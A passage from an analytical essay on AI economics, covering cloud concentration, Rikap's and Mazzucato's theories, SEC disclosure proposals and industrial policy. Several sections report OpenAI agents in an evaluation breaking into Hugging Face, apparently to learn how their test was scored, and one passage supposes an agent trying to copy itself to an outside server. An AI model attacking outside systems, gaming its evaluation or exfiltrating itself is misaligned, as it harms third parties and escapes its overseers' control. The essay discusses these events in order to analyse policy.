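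To study start-ups, she took every AI company in the Crunchbase database that had received funding between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and February 2024. She listed each company's top five investors, kept the 150 investors with the most links, and used an algorithm to group those who tended to back the same companies. Every group except those in healthcare included at least one large technology company. Google ranked third by number of AI start-ups funded, and Microsoft ranked tenth. Together with Amazon, they supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023.

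Rikap infers that these companies control most AI start-ups, which goes further than her data. A top-five investor may own a small stake and have no say in decisions, and a large company's presence in a group does not mean it controls every start-up there. The dollar figures are better evidence of dependence than the map, especially where a start-up has to spend the investment on the investor's cloud.

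### Chokepoints and the panopticon

Rikap's 2026 book, *The Rulers*, extends the argument from AI research to the whole economy. It draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms, along with data on investments, patents, conferences and open-source software. In an interview about the book, *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (Green European Journal, 2026), she distinguishes two kinds of control. A chokepoint is control of a specific market. A panopticon, named after a prison in which one guard can watch every cell, is the ability to monitor the information that passes through a network and to plan other organisations' work accordingly.

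She argues that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine several chokepoints with a panopticon that covers much of the economy. The cloud gives these companies both. She compares the cloud to a supermarket, where a firm such as Netflix rents thousands of ready-made digital services without getting the code behind them. According to her slides for a talk, *Planning (AI) innovation*, Amazon's cloud offered 50,832 services in April 2025. An Amazon engineer told her that a customer needs months of planning to move to another provider.

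A cloud company knows how much computing its customers buy and which services they use, but it cannot necessarily read what they store. This information is commercially valuable, but it is much less than the name "panopticon" suggests, since the guard in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's prison design could see into the cells. The theory also needs evidence of how often the companies act on what they know.

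### Labs, clouds or chip makers

If AI generates rents, they may go to the labs that train the models, the cloud companies that run them or the firms that design the chips. The labs look the least likely to keep them. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

A company can report a loss and still earn rent. In her Amazon study, Rikap points out that accounting rules require companies to deduct research as a cost, and that Amazon's margins are much higher if research is treated as an investment. OpenAI might likewise earn well on its current models and spend the money on the next ones. However, treating this spending as investment overstates both companies' profits, because Amazon's research figure also included the cost of running servers, and an AI model loses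 its value quickly.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading models. Quartz reports that companies increasingly choose cheaper Chinese open-weight models over American ones.

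A lab can charge extra for its newest model, but not for long. This looks more like the temporary profit from an innovation that rivals can copy than the lasting profit from controlling access to something others need. Falling prices are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a lab whose costs fall just as fast can keep the same profit margin.

Under Rikap's theory, competition from cheap models will shift profit to the cloud companies rather than eliminate it. In a June 2025 briefing listed on Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* page, she argues that American cloud companies benefit even from the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose efficient open model alarmed investors that January, because cheaper AI increases use and much of that use runs on their machines. Microsoft soon offered DeepSeek's model on its own cloud, alongside more than 1,800 others, according to Cloud Wars. AI Now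 Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* also predicts that the cloud owners will gain most.

Mazzucato was less certain, writing in Gulf News' *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good* that it was too early to tell whether more efficient AI could break the cloud companies' "stranglehold". The answer depends partly on how fast use grows. If the computing needed for a task falls 13-fold in a year and cloud prices stay the same, the three big cloud companies earn more from the task only if people run it on those companies' servers more than 13 times as often. With an open-weight model, people can instead use a smaller provider or their own machines.

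The labs do depend heavily on those clouds. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, counts ten generative AI start-ups that rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing and nine that sell their models through them. The three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to American Security Project's *Huawei and Hyperscalers*. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) disagrees that this shuts out competition in computing for generative AI. It found many providers, buyers who use several of them, and signs of falling prices, although its research ended in June 2025.

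Few newcomers could now afford to enter the AI market on the scale of the largest technology companies. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and long leases, and includes some items unrelated to AI.

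The same spending does not fit easily with Rikap's theory. In 2022 she described intellectual monopolies as companies that collect knowledge and leave the physical assets, with their risks, to others. The cloud companies now carry enormous risks from physical assets themselves, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is spending more cash than it brings in. In her 2024 report, she partly anticipates this by comparing cloud companies to landlords who charge rent for their infrastructure. But part of that charge is an ordinary return on what they have built, and they may not earn even that if demand for AI falls short.

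Nvidia, which designs the most advanced AI chips, is the world's largest company by market value, but Rikap does not count it among the rulers. She agrees that it has a chokepoint but says it lacks the rulers' broad view of the economy. Her judgement is about control, but a company with one chokepoint can earn a larger rent than a company with many if everyone has to pass through it. The cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips, although all three are also designing their own.

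Nvidia is now using its profits to build a cloud on data centres outside Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Rikap sees this as a sign of the cloud's importance. If Nvidia succeeds, it will also show that a supplier with enough rent from chips can break into the market she expects those three companies to control.

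## What the institute asks governments to do

The institute's researchers attribute rents to control over attention, data and cloud computing, and they propose that governments expose that control, bargain over it and build alternatives. They want companies to publish how they make their money, public support for AI to come with goals and conditions, and governments to provide more public infrastructure. The disclosure proposals are the most detailed, and O'Reilly and Strauss have since extended them to AI in their work at the SSRC.

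### Operating metrics for platforms

In their paper on attention rents, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato ask platforms to report operating metrics every quarter for each product with more than 100 million monthly users. The metrics would include the number of ads per page, the split between organic and paid clicks, and the traffic the product sends to other sites. If paid clicks on a shopping site rose from 20% to 45% of the total in three years, a regulator would know where to look and when the change began, though the rise would not prove that the results had got worse.

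US rules require companies to disclose much less. Listed companies file a yearly report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. They must give separate results for any "operating segment" that makes up 10% or more of revenue, profit or assets. A product that is free to users has no sales to report, so the company can include it in a larger segment. Mazzucato and Strauss give the example of Alphabet in a 2022 Gulf Times column, *Big Tech must stop hiding*. Alphabet owned at least nine products with over a billion monthly users, including Gmail, Chrome and Google Maps, but its 10-K gave a total for advertising and a few figures for YouTube and Google Cloud.

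Companies also have wide discretion over what counts as a segment. Apple reports by region rather than by product, so its filings do not show the App Store's profit. At a company with $300 billion in revenue, a product with $25 billion in sales can fall below the 10% threshold.

*Regulating Big Tech* (Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the largest platforms report their operating metrics, their free products, how they make money from data and attention, and their results for each product. The rules would eventually cover all digital platforms. In their column, Mazzucato and Strauss suggest detailed accounts for any product with at least $5 billion in annual revenue, which would include Apple's AirPods and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

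Companies could object that these reports would give away trade secrets. Mazzucato and Strauss reply that the companies already collect the figures for their own use. That answers a complaint about cost, but it doesn't address secrecy. Quarterly averages would reveal little about how an algorithm ranks results. Rivals could learn more from profit margins by product, but Mazzucato and Strauss want rivals to have some of this information. They believe Amazon's reporting hid the scale of its cloud business from competitors for too long.

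A harder problem is that platforms can game the metrics. A platform that has to report ads per page can make each ad bigger or replace its pages with an endless scroll. The regulator would have to keep revising the metrics and would need staff who understood the product well enough to notice such changes.

### AI in company filings

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), written for the SSRC, models its proposal for AI disclosure on a 2023 SEC rule about cyberattacks. Under that rule, listed companies must report a serious attack on Form 8-K within four business days and describe their defences in their annual 10-K. They must report an attack only if it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

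The SSRC proposal has these main parts:

- The SEC would add an item to the 8-K for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, a long outage, or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends.
- The 10-K would get a yearly section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests it, and which suppliers of models, data and computing it relies on.
- Congress would reverse changes in the 2012 JOBS Act that let large companies raise money privately without reporting to the public.
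- The SEC would publish guidance on what is material and prosecute companies that make false claims about their AI.

Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind an investment fund when deciding whether a company has enough shareholders that it must register with the SEC. The JOBS Act raised the threshold from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet a test of income or wealth. Suppose 1,200 wealthy investors own shares in an AI company directly, 900 more invest through a single fund, and 3,000 employees have received shares as pay. The law ignores the employees and counts the fund as one shareholder, so the total is 1,201 and the company can stay private. Counting the people behind the fund would bring the total to 2,100, and the company would have to register. Strauss and colleagues also suggest limiting how much a company can raise privately, for example to $1 billion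 over its lifetime.

Their evidence that companies disclose too little comes from 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds were positive in tone, and most of them announced deals or financial results. Companies often used a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests they did not know where to report AI news. The largest technology companies filed very few. Amazon filed the most among them, with 14, so the yearly section would probably reveal more about these companies than the incident item.

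The filings are weaker evidence of concealment. A small language model classified their tone and labelled 18% as negative, excluding those it could not classify. Companies may also have reported few AI incidents because they had few that mattered to investors.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

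OpenAI did not have to file an 8-K because it is not a listed company. It submitted confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), but that does not create a duty to report incidents. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company had a lot to do first, including work on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Microsoft is listed and owns part of OpenAI, but it would have had to report the break-in only if the event mattered to Microsoft's shareholders.

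Under the full SSRC plan, OpenAI would have passed the limit on private fundraising long ago and would be filing reports. OpenAI itself would then have made the first judgement on whether the break-in was material. An event would count as material if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances, regardless of how alarming the AI's behaviour was. In July, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents were in a test rather than a product, and that the damage fell on someone else. But an attack on another company carries an obvious legal risk, and California sued over this one on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A careful company would probably have reported the break-in.

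The case shows a limit of any rule based on what matters to investors. A bigger company can do more harm before its shareholders notice. Damage of $20 million to outsiders could ruin a start-up, but it is trivial for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers make the company bear some of the cost of the harm it does, but it may lose nothing from a near miss. If an agent tried to copy itself to an outside server and failed, the public would have good reason to want to know, but investors might not care.

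Mazzucato's list of what AI companies should reveal is closer to the public's concerns. In *Resisting digital feudalism*, a February 2025 column in PubAffairs Bruxelles, she complains that OpenAI and Anthropic hide their sources of training data, the guardrails on their models, and harms such as addictive use. Much of this would never appear in an 8-K. Strauss and colleagues concede that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk. They prefer materiality to thresholds based on a model's capabilities because courts and company boards already understand materiality. A government could use both. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, makes large developers report certain safety incidents to the state, whether or not the incidents matter to investors.

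### Setting a direction for AI

Disclosure shows how a company makes money but doesn't require it to change. Mazzucato wants governments to influence what companies build, as she argued in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, a 2022 institute working paper with Marietje Schaake, Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger. They note that the US government has funded computing and AI research since the 1950s, and that large technology companies still profit from it. Governments now compete for leadership in AI by supporting innovation broadly, they argue, and pay too little attention to its direction. They warn that the uncontrolled spread of AI could increase inequality and violate human rights. They want governments to shape the market instead, and to agree on a bolder global technology policy that aligns companies and other organisations with public goals.

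The paper's diagnosis is stronger than its recommendations, which are limited, and it was written before chatbots had made AI a mass-market business. Past public funding gives taxpayers a moral claim on the industry, but it doesn't determine how large that claim should be.

In *Governments Must Shape AI Future*, Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) give another reason for governments to act early. They argue that a dominant technology emerges from a struggle between companies, governments and universities, which can affect how centralised and proprietary it becomes. If a state only regulates the resulting technology, it acts after that struggle is over.

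Mazzucato's preferred tool is mission-oriented policy, which organises industrial policy around a stated public goal. A government might aim to halve the wait for a cancer diagnosis within five years. It would fund scanners, staff and AI systems according to how much they shortened the wait, and it could insist that patients' data stay in public hands. In *AI in the Common Interest* (2022), Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, and Mazzucato call for an "ethical by design" AI mission with conditions on public funding. They describe the method as "picking the willing", meaning investing alongside companies that accept the goal. However, an ethical AI mission is much vaguer than a shorter wait for a diagnosis, and it would be hard to tell when a government had achieved it.

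By 2025 Mazzucato was treating AI as a technology that could change every sector. In The Jordan Times' *Governing AI for the public interest* (2025), she and the competition economist Tommaso Valletti criticise Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan came with £14 billion in commitments from technology companies and a promise to increase publicly controlled computing power 20-fold by 2030. Mazzucato and Valletti argue that it spends billions on vague initiatives without clear objectives, and that much of the money could end up with foreign cloud companies. They want the government to:

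- attach conditions to its deals with technology companies
- audit algorithms to find out how they make money from attention
- favour small and domestic firms
- consider reversing Google's purchase of the London AI lab DeepMind
- impose a windfall tax on AI platforms, which profit from data on the open internet, and spend it on open-source AI.

The windfall tax would be difficult to design. A tax on profits would raise nothing from OpenAI, which is making large losses, and a tax on revenue would also apply to companies that earn no rent. Mazzucato and Valletti do not say which they have in mind.

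### Conditions on public money

The case for conditionality, meaning terms attached to public money or contracts, rests on deals in which the state took a risk and got little in return. *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026), an extract from *The Common Good Economy*, describes two such deals. In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed loans of $465 million to the carmaker Tesla and about $500 million to the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later. Tesla succeeded, but the government was to receive three million Tesla shares only if the company failed. Mazzucato would have reversed the condition, so that gains from Tesla could cover the loss on Solyndra.

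The principle is sound, but she overstates the sum. She gives a price of $258 to $479 a share for 2013, but Tesla traded below $200 all year. Three million shares would have been worth under $300 million when Tesla repaid its loan that May, which would not have covered the loss on Solyndra. The government could have asked for more shares, but Tesla might then have looked for money elsewhere.

Mazzucato's best example of conditions on public funding is the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for making and researching computer chips. Companies could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Those with projects above $150 million had to share profits beyond a certain level with the government and provide plans for their workers' childcare. She would also have required companies to give workers seats on their boards.

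Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for holding back growth, object that conditions on subsidies delay the factories the money is meant to build. Mazzucato accepts that too many conditions can stifle a business, but replies that every contract has terms and that good ones can push a company to invest. Both sides could be right about different conditions. A requirement to prepare a childcare plan takes time before construction starts, while a profit-sharing requirement costs a company nothing until it does well. Mazzucato gives examples but doesn't compare what subsidised companies built under strict and loose terms, which would test her argument.

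### Public infrastructure and public skills

The institute also wants the state to own more and know more, because a government that depends on a few suppliers cannot bargain hard with them. Digital public infrastructure usually means shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. In a 2024 institute paper, Mazzucato, David Eaves and Beatriz Vasconcellos argued that technical features such as open standards are not enough to make it "public", and that it also has to serve the common good. For example, a government could open a payments system to every bank, and one company's app could still handle most of the payments.

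*The Common Good Economy* turns the idea of the common good into a "compass" with five points. *Can Capitalism Serve the Common Good?*, a September 2026 Chicago Booth Review podcast episode with Mazzucato, lists them as purpose, participation, shared knowledge, shared rewards and accountability. The points are useful for assessing a project, but they do not settle what a government should do when, for example, wider participation would delay the project in achieving its purpose.

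In the institute's work on state capability, Mazzucato argues that governments have lost expertise because of high private salaries and decades of outsourcing to consultants. Ramos and Mazzucato want governments to be able to develop sensitive AI systems without relying on private companies. Rebuilding expertise is probably the least controversial of the proposals, because even a government that only wanted to regulate or buy AI would need people who understood it.

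Mazzucato and Rikap differ over how much the state should own. Mazzucato supports EuroStack, a proposal for independent European cloud computing, chips, AI and data. She wants governments to run it as a public good, but she and Valletti would link existing assets and not necessarily replace everything the large technology companies own. They hope for a competitive market with many smaller firms.

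Rikap expects less from competition. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), she and four co-authors call for a publicly led alternative that would include computing infrastructure, a search engine and basic AI models, run by new public institutions independent of companies and of the government of the day. Her position follows from her theory of intellectual monopoly, under which a European company that took over the cloud giants' role would have the same reasons to extract rent.

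Cost is the main objection to both plans, since no European government could match what the largest American technology companies are spending. A public cloud would also have to buy most of its advanced chips from Nvidia, so some of the rent would go to Nvidia instead. Cheap open-weight models make a modest public cloud more realistic. If it ran them for hospitals and universities, it would not need to compete with the most advanced models, and those customers would have an alternative when a supplier raised its prices.

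### The case against missions

Mazzucato's critics doubt that the state is as good an innovator as she believes. In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi argue that she credits governments with things that others made. In their view, an agency may pay for early research without foreseeing the product it leads to, and most of the work of developing that product happens in the market. Customers spend their own money, so a bad idea soon runs out of funds in the market, whereas a ministry can keep one going for years. They add that taxes take money from other projects, which then never happen.

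This objection has some force in AI. Mazzucato cites a 1970s programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid universities to develop speech recognition. She reports that it produced systems with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Today's language models came decades later, after enormous private spending. She also says that public money supported early work on neural networks, which is more closely linked to today's models because they are built on that technology. But neither example shows what would have happened without state funding.

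*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, questions the comparison with the Apollo programme. Landing on the moon was an engineering problem with one customer and a clear end point. Social problems rarely have either. People disagree about what would solve them, and a large budget attracts companies that want a share of it.

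The economist Luigi Zingales argues this last point in the Chicago Booth Review episode, where he calls the common good "the oldest con in Washington". He says that every lobbyist claims to serve it, and that the companies Mazzucato wants to restrain keep capturing the government that would have to restrain them. Mazzucato and Valletti give an example themselves when they complain that the head of Microsoft UK chairs the British government's advisory council on industrial strategy.

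Mazzucato replies that governments already design markets through patents, procurement and bailouts, so a state that stands back leaves the existing terms in place. She wants governments to agree goals and rewards with companies in the contract, before the companies receive the money, and to rebuild the expertise needed to enforce those terms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the market is neutral, but it doesn't answer Zingales's objection, because a captured government would write weak contracts too. The CHIPS Act shows that a government can impose real conditions on powerful companies, but those companies wanted a subsidy, whereas the largest AI companies can raise more money privately than most governments could offer them.

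### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted Mazzucato's language more readily than her conditions. The podcast's presenters say she has advised Brazil, South Africa, Scotland and Barbados, and they also found her language in the manifesto of Keir Starmer, the British opposition leader who later became prime minister. His government promised a "mission-driven approach", according to Global Government Forum's *'Global race of our lives'* (2025), and then produced the AI plan that she and Valletti attacked for lacking objectives. The plan's goal of 20 times more public computing power matches their wish for public infrastructure, but they would object to buying the equipment and services for it from the same few companies.

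The CHIPS Act is the clearest case of conditionality, although it concerns chips rather than AI, and nothing in Mazzucato's account suggests that Congress acted on the institute's advice. The European Union's Digital Services Act is the closest match on disclosure. It makes online platforms publish their number of EU users every six months, but does not require the accounts for each product that the institute wants. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the AI incident item. Strauss and colleagues proposed it when President Trump wanted companies to report twice a year instead of every quarter, and presented faster incident reports as a fair exchange.

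### Loss of control

The institute's researchers write little about the danger that people could lose control of AI systems. Ramos and Mazzucato touched on it in 2022, noting that developers are often surprised by how powerful their systems are and doubting that governments could repair the damage afterwards. They therefore argued for steering AI earlier, but did not discuss systems that act against their developers' wishes.

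In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) say that company filings should cover the risks that market competition creates and leave out a runaway superintelligence. This is in line with O'Reilly's earlier view that many of the most pressing risks lie in companies' financial aims.

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit that division well. Competition may explain why a company tests powerful agents with weak safeguards, and a yearly report on those safeguards might have prompted OpenAI to improve them. But the agents were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. This earned OpenAI nothing, and the company's profit motive would not have helped anyone predict it. Public ownership would not remove the danger either, because a public cloud running the same agents with the same safeguards could have had the same break-in.
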